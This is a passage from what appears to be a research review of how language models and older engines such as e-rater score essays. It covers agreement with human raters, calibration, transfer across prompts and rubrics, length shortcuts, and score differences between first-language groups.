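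A school has to detect such an error before it can correct it. Kucia and colleagues started with five human-scored essays and resampled them 10,000 times to obtain a 95% confidence interval for the average error. If the interval included zero, they added five more essays and repeated the calculation. On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough in at least 90% of cases. The median on ASAP 2.0 was ten, but detecting the error of Llama with the full rubric took 1,460 essays on one part of the dataset because the average error was so small.

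Five essays may reveal a large error in Llama's scores, but a school should use at least 50 to decide how much to add to them. Llama's errors on grammar have a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, so an estimate of the average error is uncertain by about 0.55 points either way with five essays and by about 0.17 with 50. Checking after every five essays also makes a false alarm more likely.

### Results with 2026 models

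Those five models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 22 mostly newer models the official ASAP 2.0 rubric. The best of the 18 open-weight models, GLM-5.2, reached 0.60 on 1,000 essays, no better than Llama. Two proprietary Anthropic models did much better, but on only 50 essays.

Other researchers used different kinds of writing. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on a scale of 0 to 100. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, tested two Chinese models on the original ASAP. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 ASAP essays.

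| Writing | Best models tested | QWK | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, 1,000 essays | GLM-5.2 | 0.60 | Rangel and Davalos |
| ASAP 2.0, 50 essays | Claude Fable 5.1; Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75; 0.73 | Rangel and Davalos |
| ASAP, average of eight prompts | Qwen3.7-Max; DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45; 0.43 | Jin and colleagues |
| Cambridge assignments | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | Corsi and colleagues |
| Nottingham assignments | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | Corsi and colleagues |
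| Manchester Metropolitan assignments | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | Corsi and colleagues |
| ENEM, average of five criteria | Llama 3.3 70B; Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | Sunkavalli |

The strongest models may therefore already meet the 0.70 threshold on ASAP 2.0, where human raters agree at 0.745. But the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, and the 50 essays may have been easier to score than the rest. Another model, MiniMax-M2.7, reached 0.61 on them but only 0.50 on all 1,000.

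The British results test more directly whether a model can score any group of writers. GPT-5.4 marked psychology assignments at all three universities, with the same form of instructions. Its QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.35 at Nottingham and 0.28 at Manchester Metropolitan. Manchester Metropolitan had more work with very high or very low marks, which the models score badly. Corsi and colleagues found that, for the three models' combined marks, this explained only 12% of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest came from larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan on work with similar marks.

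The models may be worse at scoring the Manchester assignments, or the human marks there may be less consistent. Each assignment had only one final mark, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a university could not have predicted its own result from another university's.

### Length and scores that bunch in the middle

Language models' scores depend less on essay length than those of the ASAP 2.0 raters. Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores, compared with a median of 0.42 between length and the open-weight models' scores. When they used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into scores, length alone reached a QWK of 0.69, higher than any open-weight model's.

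A model that disagrees with the raters may therefore measure writing quality better than a word count that agrees with them. How much better depends on how well length indicates quality, which these correlations can't show. The pattern also varies by dataset. On ELLIPSE, Kucia and colleagues found that Llama's scores correlated more strongly with length (0.33) than human scores did (0.18).

The models' scores also commonly bunch in a narrower range than human scores. In Rangel and Davalos's study, 97% of the open-weight models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to those that raters had scored 1. On the British assignments, when the human marks for two pieces of work differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only about 3.

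Part of this bunching is a statistical effect. An essay with a human score of 6 is more likely than most to have received a generous rating, so even a perfect scorer would give such essays less than 6 on average. Rater error also makes human scores more spread out than true scores. If raters' scores correlate at about 0.745, true scores should have roughly 86% of the spread of a single rater's scores. The typical open-weight model's scores had only 62% of the human spread, so rater error can't explain all of the bunching.

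Sunkavalli checked this on ASAP by grouping essays by one rater's score and measuring the models' errors against the other rater's. The models still favoured weak essays over strong ones on two of the four prompts. They showed no such pattern on a third prompt and the reverse pattern on the remaining one, a narrative task. Bunching is therefore common but not inevitable, and a correction that works for one task could worsen scores on another.

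### Changing the instructions or the model

Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the instructions on a separate sample of about 150 assignments. The model received no rubric, a short list of grade boundaries or the full rubric. Some versions also gave it the usual distribution of marks, with or without a warning about bunching marks together. The model marked directly, criterion by criterion or by choosing a degree class first.

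The typical error (root-mean-square error) of Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across the 27 versions, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Each model did best with different instructions. Neither the full rubric nor the warning about bunching helped any of the models. The rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks, and the warning made Claude slightly less accurate. The best version often differed between universities, but chance may explain much of that, since only 27 assignments came from one university.

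Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, found something similar for short answers, using one small model. Agreement was lower with the expert rubric than with no rubric on four of ten questions, though on one of the four the difference was only 0.001. They also had a second model study the first model's scoring errors and then revise the instructions for writing rubrics. On nine of the ten questions, at least one of the resulting rubrics did better than both the expert rubric and no rubric. But this method learns from hundreds of human-scored answers, so it is not zero-shot scoring.

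These results weaken the case for zero-shot scoring more than the modest QWK values do. If agreement is just as good without a rubric, the model is probably relying largely on a general idea of good writing that it learned in training, rather than on the rubric that was supposed to define what it measures. That general idea may match many rubrics well, but a school can't assume that a new rubric will change what the scores measure.

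Replacing the model can change scores even when the instructions stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, which have a scale of 0 to 1,000:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

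A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well. During the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Rescoring the same 20 essays with each version would usually have detected four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

By contrast, the same version gives very similar scores when it marks an essay repeatedly. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, with the randomness in its choice of words set to the minimum. The reliability of a single mark was between 0.97 and 0.999, and 87% to 99% of assignments stayed in the same degree class, depending on the model. Sunkavalli allowed more randomness, but nine of the 12 models still reached a repeatability of 0.80 with one score per essay.

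Averaging different models did not remove their errors either. The average of the three models was not reliably better than the best single model at any university. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias. That is likely, given the bunching, but an unusually harsh or generous human mark would also make all three models appear wrong in the same direction. A second, independent human mark would show how much of the shared error comes from the models.

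### Whether the models have seen the essays before

The ASAP essays have been public since 2012, so a model may have read them, and their scores, during training. Sunkavalli looked for signs of this by giving 11 models the first 150 words of essays from ASAP and the ENEM collection and having them continue. A model should reproduce more of the wording of an essay it has memorised than of a newly generated one. None of the 22 combinations of model and dataset met the criterion for suspecting memorisation.

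This test can detect only word-for-word recall, and Sunkavalli calls it weak. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes research showing that methods like this one, which do not search the training data, are ineffective at detecting contamination. A model could also have learned from published sample essays how ASAP raters score, without being able to recite any of those essays.

Two other results suggest that memorised scores are not the main reason for the agreement. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only about 0.44 on ASAP, which would be surprising if they could recall many of its scores. GPT-5.4 reached 0.61 on the Cambridge assignments, which the researchers collected from students and which are unlikely to have been in its training data.

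Corsi and colleagues also cite reviews that found agreement was best on standard public datasets and much weaker on classroom writing. Contamination could cause this difference, but so could more careful human scoring in the public datasets.

### What a small set of human scores can repair

A few dozen human-scored essays can be enough to correct a model that is too harsh or too generous on average. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's marks on the British assignments reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Corsi and colleagues then also stretched the bunched marks to match the human spread. This raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6 marks, because stretching also enlarges each assignment's error.

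Rangel and Davalos report a much larger gain on ASAP 2.0. They combined the average score of the three best open-weight models with essay length, and used human-scored essays to set where each point on the scale begins. QWK reached 0.72 with 25 human-scored essays and 0.76 with 100. When they fitted the method on six prompts and tested it on the seventh, QWK averaged 0.74.

Rangel and Davalos's comparison does not support their conclusion that calibration, not model capacity, limits zero-shot scoring. With 100 human-scored essays but without length as a feature, the three open-weight models together reached 0.62 and the best single model 0.54, both below the threshold. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding length, which restores the raters' preference for long essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature for important decisions.

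Even after correction, a model can make many wrong decisions near a pass mark. In Sunkavalli's study, the most severe of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all ENEM essays at a pass mark of 600. Correcting its average error with 100 human-scored essays reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

Fine-tuning can also improve how a model ranks essays. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on ASAP and reached an average QWK of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for Qwen3.7-Max without fine-tuning. According to Rangel and Davalos, Gayed needed only 480 essays to bring a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.70 on TOEFL11. But a fine-tuned model again depends on a particular set of essays and raters, and Jin and colleagues tested theirs only on the eight prompts it was trained on.

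### Whether a model's reasons are evidence about the construct

A model's reasons for a score are evidence about the construct only if the strengths and faults they name actually affected the score.

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared the reasons that seven older models and a human rater gave for their scores on 30 responses to an email task in Chinese. The models had been given a few scored examples. The researchers converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between the model's list and the rater's, with a maximum of 1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, similarity averaged 0.57 when its score matched the rater's and 0.62 when the scores differed by a point, so the reasons were no less alike when the scores disagreed. The measure is crude, since two explanations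 can use similar words about grammar and reach opposite conclusions, but the result does not support treating reasons that resemble a human rater's as a sign of a correct score.

Jin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model can score accurately without giving good reasons. Their model wrote feedback on an essay and then gave a score. They trained one version only to score accurately and another to write good feedback as well. Both versions' scores agreed with human scores almost equally well, at 0.802 and 0.803. But human judges preferred the second version's feedback to the first's in 96% of comparisons, and they preferred even the untrained model's feedback to the first version's in 89%. The researchers suggest that the first version learned to predict scores directly from the essay, so its feedback no longer affected the score. A testing programme therefore can't assume that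 a model's reasons are sound because its scores are accurate.

A model's reasons are more useful for finding mistakes. If a model gives as a reason that an essay ignores opposing views, but a teacher can see a paragraph about them, the teacher has grounds to doubt the score. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of scoring teaching quality, checks reasons by deleting sentences. Removing the sentences a model identifies as important should change its score more than removing others does.

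Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria in the internal calculations of 25 small language models. They began with 26 good answers from an English test for Taiwanese students and had another model worsen one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the worsened quality in all 104 altered answers. The researchers compared the scoring models' internal activity on the original and altered answers to obtain a numerical pattern for each criterion. They then added these patterns to the models' calculations and measured the change in the overall score.

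If an answer had poor grammar, adding the grammar pattern raised its score barely more than adding the pattern for another criterion. The average advantage was 0.007 points, or about 2% of the effect. It was similarly small in the seven models that agreed best with human raters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria do not act as separate controls on the score, so a label such as "grammar" may not correspond to a separate judgment inside the model.

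However, they measured only the overall score. A scorer that judged grammar and vocabulary separately and then added the results would also give a higher total when either rose. The models were also small and had no training in following instructions, so larger models may work differently. Another experiment could ask for separate grammar and vocabulary scores. If adding the grammar pattern raised both equally, that would be much better evidence that the two scores come from a single judgment.

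## What transfer tests show about validity

Automated scorers usually agree less well with raters on new prompts or datasets. Such a fall can be evidence against a scorer's validity, but it isn't always. A scorer that measures writing quality should match raters' scores wherever they judge that quality. If agreement falls sharply on new essays, the scorer probably learned something that predicted scores only in the old ones, such as the vocabulary of a particular topic.

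Messick thought that researchers can probably learn more about what scores mean from studies of expected differences across groups and settings than from the usual patterns of correlation. The differences have to be expected, so before running a transfer test, researchers need to work out how a valid scorer would behave on the new essays, and sometimes it should disagree with the new raters.

Transfer tests provide evidence about several steps of a validity argument. A cross-prompt test within one examination provides evidence about generalisation, because a student's result would depend on which prompt came up if the scorer were accurate on only some prompts. A cross-dataset test provides only indirect evidence about extrapolation, because it uses essays by different people, whereas a direct test requires other writing by the same students.

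*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) connects generalisation in the machine-learning sense with another step, explanation, which leads from scores to the construct. Transfer tests are most useful for this step because they can help rule out other explanations of a high QWK.

### Why falls and successes can both mislead

An automated scorer may agree less with human raters on a new task because the task tests a different construct. For example, a scorer that measures the quality of arguments well should disagree with raters who score stories for plot and description.

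An unchanged scorer can also look worse when the raters are less consistent or the scores span a narrower range. Within one French examination, Wilkens and colleagues found that their best model had a QWK of 0.91 on essays that both raters had placed at the same level, 0.86 where the raters differed by one level and 0.81 where they differed by two. The disputed essays may be harder to score, but their reference levels are also less certain.

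A successful transfer test can be just as misleading as a failed one. Essay length predicts scores in many timed tests, so a program that only counted words could transfer from one test to another. The table shows the four possible cases.

| Agreement on new essays | Scorer measures the intended quality | Scorer relies on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Both sets of raters judge the same quality on comparable scales | The shortcut predicts scores in both datasets, as length often does in timed tests |
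| Falls | The construct, scale, raters or spread of scores has changed | The shortcut worked only on the old essays, as topic words do |

A transfer result identifies the row, but a claim about validity depends on the column. How much the result helps depends on how differently the two kinds of scorer would perform:

$$\frac{P(\text{quality}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{quality})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{quality})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

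Suppose a researcher thinks a scorer is equally likely to measure quality or rely on length. If both kinds of scorer would have an 80% chance of transferring between two timed tests, success leaves the odds at 1 to 1. On essays of nearly equal length, the chance of transfer might be 70% for a scorer that measures quality and 10% for one that relies on length. Success there would raise the odds that the scorer measures quality to 7 to 1, and failure would lower them to 1 to 3.

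### Errors of scale and errors of order

Part of a fall in QWK may come from how the scorer uses the scale. A developer can correct this error by shifting or stretching the machine scores, which leaves their correlation with the human scores unchanged.

Suppose the six essays from the earlier example, with human scores from 1 to 6, come from a new dataset. The three essays that the machine scored 3 have an average human score of 2, and the three it scored 4 average 5. Replacing each 3 with a 2 and each 4 with a 5 therefore raises QWK from about 0.47 to 0.87 without changing how the machine ranks the essays.

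In a larger dataset with the same pattern, ten human-scored essays from each group would usually be enough to estimate these averages to within half a point.

If the machine had instead given the six essays 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4, QWK would be 0.16 and the correlation only 0.29. The human scores would average 3 for the essays the machine scored 3, and 4 for those it scored 4, so adjusting its scores to match these averages would change nothing. Stretching the scores could raise QWK to at most 0.29, because they don't separate most of the better essays from the worse ones.

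Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the correlation, as well as QWK before and after recalibration, with separate essays for recalibration and testing. The BERT scorer that Nguyen moved from FCE to IELTS with 50 new essays is close to the first case, since it ranked the essays much better than its QWK indicated.

Good results after recalibration are limited evidence of validity. If a scorer needs recalibration in a new setting, it can't support the claim that a score of 4 means the same in both settings. Recalibration also doesn't remove shortcuts, so a scorer that relied on essay length could recover its performance just as well as one that measured quality.

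### Keeping the essays and changing the rubric

To find out whether a scorer can apply new criteria, researchers can give it a new rubric for essays that it has already seen. Essays with human scores on several rubrics make this possible. Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, produced a suitable dataset by having seven graduate students score 500 PERSUADE essays. Each essay has a score from 0 to 4 on six rubrics, which cover three skills:

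- *Information analysis*: synthesising several sources, and evaluating the strength of evidence.
- *Argument generation*: using counterarguments, and relying on facts more than opinions.
- *Logical reasoning*: drawing specific conclusions, and avoiding fallacies.

The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on these scores, giving it the rubric with each essay. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (α). Like QWK, α is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises larger disagreements more.

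*When Rubrics Change*, a July 2026 study of the same 500 essays, separates the effect of a new rubric from that of new essays. Its researchers set aside 100 essays for testing. They trained Llama on four rubrics and tested it on the other two, then repeated this until they had held out each skill once. In the hardest condition, the test essays were new as well. In another, the model had trained on the test essays, but only with their human scores on the other four rubrics. Combining the two studies gives these results:

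| Scorer | Rubric in training | Test essays in training | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama (Peczuh and colleagues) | Yes | No | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | No | Yes, with scores on other rubrics | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | No | No | 0.35 |
| Llama without fine-tuning | No | No | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini without fine-tuning | No | No | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 without fine-tuning | No | No | 0.48 |

On new essays, α fell by about 0.24, from 0.59 with familiar rubrics to 0.35 with new ones. With new rubrics, α was only 0.07 lower on new essays than on familiar ones. Changing the rubric therefore appears to matter much more than changing the essays. These differences are approximate because the model trained on fewer scores when researchers withheld two rubrics, and on fewer still when they also withheld the test essays. The test essays were also new only in a limited sense, since the random split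 probably left other essays on the same topics in the training data.

The model depended on the rubric's descriptions of each level when the rubric was new. When Peczuh and colleagues gave it only the rubric's name and a one-line definition, α fell from 0.35 to 0.01. On familiar rubrics, removing the descriptions barely changed the α of their best version, which went from 0.61 to 0.60. An ordinary test with a familiar rubric therefore can't show whether a scorer is applying the written criteria or only what it learned from earlier scores.

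Even with the descriptions, Llama sometimes misapplied a new rubric. It gave one essay a 3 for synthesising sources because it treated the essay's mentions of the *Mona Lisa* and other forms of artistic expression as sources. The human score was 0 because the essay cited no sources.

These values of α probably overstate how well the scorers perform. The researchers pooled the scores from all six rubrics before calculating α, and typical scores differ greatly between rubrics. For example, raters gave 57% of essays a 0 for synthesising sources and 73% a 2 for evaluating evidence. Based on Peczuh and colleagues' published counts, a program that ignored the essays and always gave the most common score for each rubric would have a pooled α of about 0.45 on the 500 essays. That is slightly above the 0.42 that their fine-tuned Llama reached on new rubrics.

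Such a program would need to know the most common scores in advance. A scorer facing a new rubric does not know them, but could guess some from the descriptions, since few school essays cite several sources. The results for separate skills are more informative. On the two information-analysis rubrics, the program would reach about 0.6 without reading the essays, well above Llama's 0.38. On the two logical-reasoning rubrics, it would reach about zero, while Llama reached 0.30, so Llama distinguished better reasoning from worse to some extent. A future study should report α for each new rubric separately, because a program that gave every essay the same score could not then do better than chance.

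To improve scoring, the 2026 study also trained Llama to predict six general traits along with the rubric score. The traits, which GPT-4.1 labelled, included how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. On new rubrics and new essays, this raised macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare scores as much weight as common ones, from 0.35 to 0.40. But α rose only from 0.35 to 0.36, and it fell from 0.41 to 0.37 when the model had already seen the test essays.

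The researchers describe the traits as independent of the rubrics, which is doubtful because one trait is how far an essay considers other viewpoints and one rubric covers the use of counterarguments. When the researchers withheld that rubric, the model still learned something very similar from GPT-4.1's labels. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked those labels against human judgments.

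The untrained Llama may be another example of a scale error. It matched the exact human score almost as often as the fine-tuned model (37% against 40%), but its α was much lower. The researchers explain that it used only a few of the five levels. They did not report a correlation for each rubric, so it is unclear how much recalibration would help.

### Isolating other causes

To study how differences between writers affect automated scoring, researchers should keep the prompts, rubric and raters the same. TOEFL11 suits this because candidates with 11 native languages answered the same eight prompts. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* used a scorer trained on two prompts from outside TOEFL11, so its training data covered none of the eight topics. Researchers can then compare the scorer's errors on essays that received the same human score but came from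 different language groups.

The three datasets that Choi and colleagues used differ in writers, scale and traits, so comparing results across them can't isolate the effect of the writers.

Researchers can check whether the construct changes between two datasets by having each dataset's raters score a sample of the other's essays, using their own rubric. If the two groups rank the same essays similarly, differences in what they value can't explain much of the drop in the automated scorer's agreement with raters on the new dataset. If the groups rank them differently, no scorer could agree closely with both.

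A scorer's correlation with a human rater can fall on a new dataset partly because the raters there agree less with each other. Suppose the scorer's correlation with one rater falls from 0.75 to 0.62, while the correlation between raters falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Dividing the first correlation by the square root of the second estimates the scorer's correlation with the true scores. That estimate falls from 0.84 to 0.77, so nearly half of the apparent loss comes from less consistent ratings.

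In Peczuh and colleagues' study, inconsistent human scoring can't explain all of Llama's difficulties, even on familiar rubrics. On the rubric for drawing conclusions, the second group of raters agreed with the first at an average QWK of 0.69, while Llama's α was 0.38. QWK and α are different measures, but the gap is large.

The transferred scorer can also be compared with one trained on the new dataset. If the locally trained scorer reaches 0.80 agreement with raters and the transferred scorer reaches 0.40, the new essays are clearly scorable and the transferred scorer is missing something. If both reach 0.40, as might happen on a difficult dataset like ICLE++, transfer explains little of the low agreement. However, the locally trained scorer may have learned a shortcut specific to that dataset. The transferred scorer lacks that shortcut, so it could agree less well with raters even if it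 measures quality equally well.

The most direct check for a suspected shortcut is to test the scorer on essays in which the shortcut doesn't predict quality. ICLE++ does this for length. Researchers can also make such a set from an ordinary dataset by selecting equal numbers of short, medium and long essays at every human score. A scorer that only counted words would have zero correlation with the human scores on this set. A good scorer might do somewhat worse than usual, because length is a partly legitimate clue to quality, but it should still rank the essays well. The human scores need to be interpreted with care, because raters may also overvalue length.

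The scorer's errors on the new dataset can provide further evidence with little extra work. If the scorer relies too much on length, it should score long essays higher than raters do and short essays lower. The same error at every length would suggest a difference in scale instead.

### Whether a scorer needs to work elsewhere

There is a strong case that a scorer's failure on another dataset does not undermine its validity for its intended use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition in the American testing profession's joint standards, which ties validity to the proposed uses of a test. An examination board that uses a scorer only for French certification makes no claim about American schoolchildren's essays. Boards also train human raters for a particular rubric, and nobody calls a rater's scores invalid because that rater would need retraining to mark a different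 examination.

Knowledge specific to one task can also be part of the construct. A scorer for the ASAP task about mooring airships should look for the obstacles described in the source text, even though they don't help score other prompts. Wilkens and colleagues report that earlier research found task-specific features transfer poorly but perform better on their own task. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, similarly warn that fine-tuning a language model for one task may make it worse at another. A board could reasonably accept poorer transfer in exchange for better scoring on the task it uses.

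Good results elsewhere cannot replace local evidence. Messick pointed out that general evidence about a construct may need support from specific evidence that a test is relevant and useful in its setting. A scorer that succeeded on five other datasets could still fail on the essays a board wants it to score.

The main reply is that no testing programme stays the same. The French examination that Wilkens and colleagues studied, for example, regularly adds prompts, and its candidates vary widely. In 2024, candidates for the computer-based version came from 88 countries. Some had learned French as a foreign language, some had used it at school, and some spoke it as a first language. A scorer that worked only for last year's prompts and candidates would soon be unreliable. The risk is substantial. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which QWK was 0.225 lower when the scorer had not been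 trained on the prompt.

This reply supports a narrower requirement than transfer to every dataset. A board should test its scorer on later prompts and later groups of candidates, because those are the changes its own examination will undergo. A company that sells a scorer as a general measure of writing is making a much broader claim, which needs cross-dataset evidence.

A scorer's failure on another dataset can matter even to a board that claims validity only for its own examination, if the cause also affects that examination. Suppose a scorer fails on essays of equal length because it relies on length. It relies on length in the board's examination too, but the fault is hard to notice there because long essays usually get high scores from raters as well. Candidates who learn this could raise their scores by padding their essays. If the scorer fails only because the other dataset uses a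 different scale, the board can ignore the result.

Even a scorer that passes these tests needs further checks. Casabianca and colleagues recommend comparing machine and human scores before a scorer comes into use and continually afterwards. A sample of 100 human-scored essays gives only a rough check on how well a scorer ranks essays, since a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.86. Checking 100 essays for each of the 852 prompts in the French study would require 85,200 human-scored essays. A programme that keeps a human rater on every essay already has these scores, but one that replaces its raters has to pay for them separately, or combine prompts and risk missing a failure on one of them.

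## Differences between groups of writers and evidence from scorers in use

A scorer can agree well with raters overall and still misjudge one group of writers, because overall statistics mostly reflect the largest groups. Suppose a scorer has a QWK of 0.80 and no average error. If it instead scored one group, 5% of the candidates, half a standard deviation lower than raters do, QWK would fall only to about 0.795. The overall SMD would be −0.025, far inside the usual limit of 0.15.

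The simplest way to look for such a problem is to calculate the SMD separately for each group. Two groups may have different average scores because one writes better, so checking for bias means checking whether the difference grows or shrinks when a machine replaces the rater. Errors can still cancel out within a group, for example when a scorer gives weak writers scores that are too high and strong writers scores that are too low.

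Researchers can also compare accuracy by calculating agreement with human raters within each group. QWK is unreliable for this comparison if one group's scores vary less than another's.

A more searching comparison takes essays with the same human score and asks whether the machine scores one group's essays higher than another's. It has a trap, however. Human scores contain error, so a high score from a group that usually scores low is more likely to have been a generous one. If ρ is the reliability of the human scores and μ is the average for group *g*, the expected true score *T* of an essay with human score *H* is

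$$E[T \mid H, g] = \rho H + (1-\rho)\,\mu_g$$

If reliability is 0.80 and two groups average 3.6 and 3.1, essays that raters scored 3.5 have expected true scores of 3.52 in the first group and 3.42 in the second. A machine that gave every essay its true score would therefore seem to favour the first group by 0.10. Researchers can avoid this, as Sunkavalli did, by using one rater's scores to sort the essays by score and another's to judge the machine.

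### E-rater and essays from mainland China

In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared e-rater's scores on GRE essays with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did. This is the best-known group difference ETS has found. The researchers found it especially puzzling because they saw no such gap for other Asian countries, or even for Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland.

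According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that Korean, Chinese, Taiwanese and Hong Kong students generally got higher scores on the TOEFL from e-rater than from human raters.

First language alone can't explain the GRE gap, given the results for Taiwan. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS's suggestion that coaching may be a cause. Coaching schools in mainland China often have students memorise long passages to reproduce in the test. Human raters who recognise such a passage may give it a fairly low score because it is somewhat off topic, while e-rater rewards its correct grammar and clear structure. A second post, *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, quotes ETS's later finding that "shell text", stock wording that fits many prompts, was common in GRE essays from China, as was wording copied from the prompt.

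In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) combined statistical analysis with a human review of essays. They concluded that raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater may decide that an essay that hardly addresses the question can't get more than a 3, however fluent it is. Suppose a weighted scorer gives 85% of the weight to language and structure, on which the essay earns 5.5, and 15% to relevance, on which it earns 2. The essay would score about 5.0 because good language makes up for irrelevance in the weighted sum, whereas the rater's rule would cap it at 3.

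If this explanation is right, the raters' scores were closer to what the GRE is meant to measure, because a memorised passage is not the candidate's own analysis. But raters who spot a stock opening may also undervalue the original writing that follows it. Ramineni and Williamson left open whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human scoring or both. Researchers could investigate this by removing the stock sentences from a sample of essays and having new raters score the rest.

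The effect on candidates depended on how ETS used e-rater. On the GRE, ETS uses it only to check the human score, a procedure that Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*. If e-rater and the first rater agree closely enough, the rater's score stands. If not, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores, adding another rating if those differ by more than a point. Bridgeman and colleagues saw the gap for mainland China as a reason to keep this procedure instead of averaging human and e-rater scores.

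On the TOEFL, e-rater's score counts towards the result. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) recommended this in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL Independent and Integrated Prompts*, provided that e-rater's score and the human rater's differ by no more than 1.5 points on the independent task or 1.0 on the integrated one. On the independent task, an e-rater score one point above the rater's would therefore not lead to an extra reading and, if the two scores count equally, would make the average half a point higher than the rater's score.

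Even when e-rater is used only to check human scores, it can have a small effect on a group's results, because it determines which essays get a second reading. If it scores a group too high, its scores will disagree more often with human scores that are too low by chance than with those that are too high by chance. Second readings then correct more of the low scores, and the group's average rises slightly, even though only human scores count.

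### First-language differences in a 2026 scorer

Newer scorers can differ from human raters in the opposite direction. The Hechinger Report describes ETS research in which ChatGPT gave Asian American students lower scores than human raters did. John Maurice Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026) reports a similar pattern for East Asian writers.

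Gayed's scorer was Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 480 essays from two prompts. It scored all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, which were written to eight prompts not used in the fine-tuning. It assigned the same band as ETS (low, medium or high) to 78% of them, with a QWK of 0.70. The scorer generalised successfully across prompts. QWK on individual prompts ranged only from 0.68 to 0.73, and any advantage on the two prompts closest in theme to the training topics was no larger than would be expected by chance.

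The differences between first languages were much larger. In the table, the offset is how many standard deviations the model's scores for a language group were above or below the average for essays in the same ETS band. The last two columns give the percentages of medium and high essays that the model placed in the correct band.

| First language | Rated high by ETS | Offset | Medium essays correct | High essays correct |
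|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 64% | 86% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 76% | 79% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 79% | 80% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 84% | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 87% | 74% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 84% | 71% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 89% | 69% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 89% | 57% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 90% | 59% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 92% | 52% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 88% | 58% |

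The difference between German and Japanese speakers barely shows in the model's overall accuracy. The model placed 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays in the correct band. But if a university required a high score and relied on the model, it would wrongly reject 48% of the Japanese speakers whose essays ETS had rated high, compared with 14% of the German speakers whose essays ETS had rated high.

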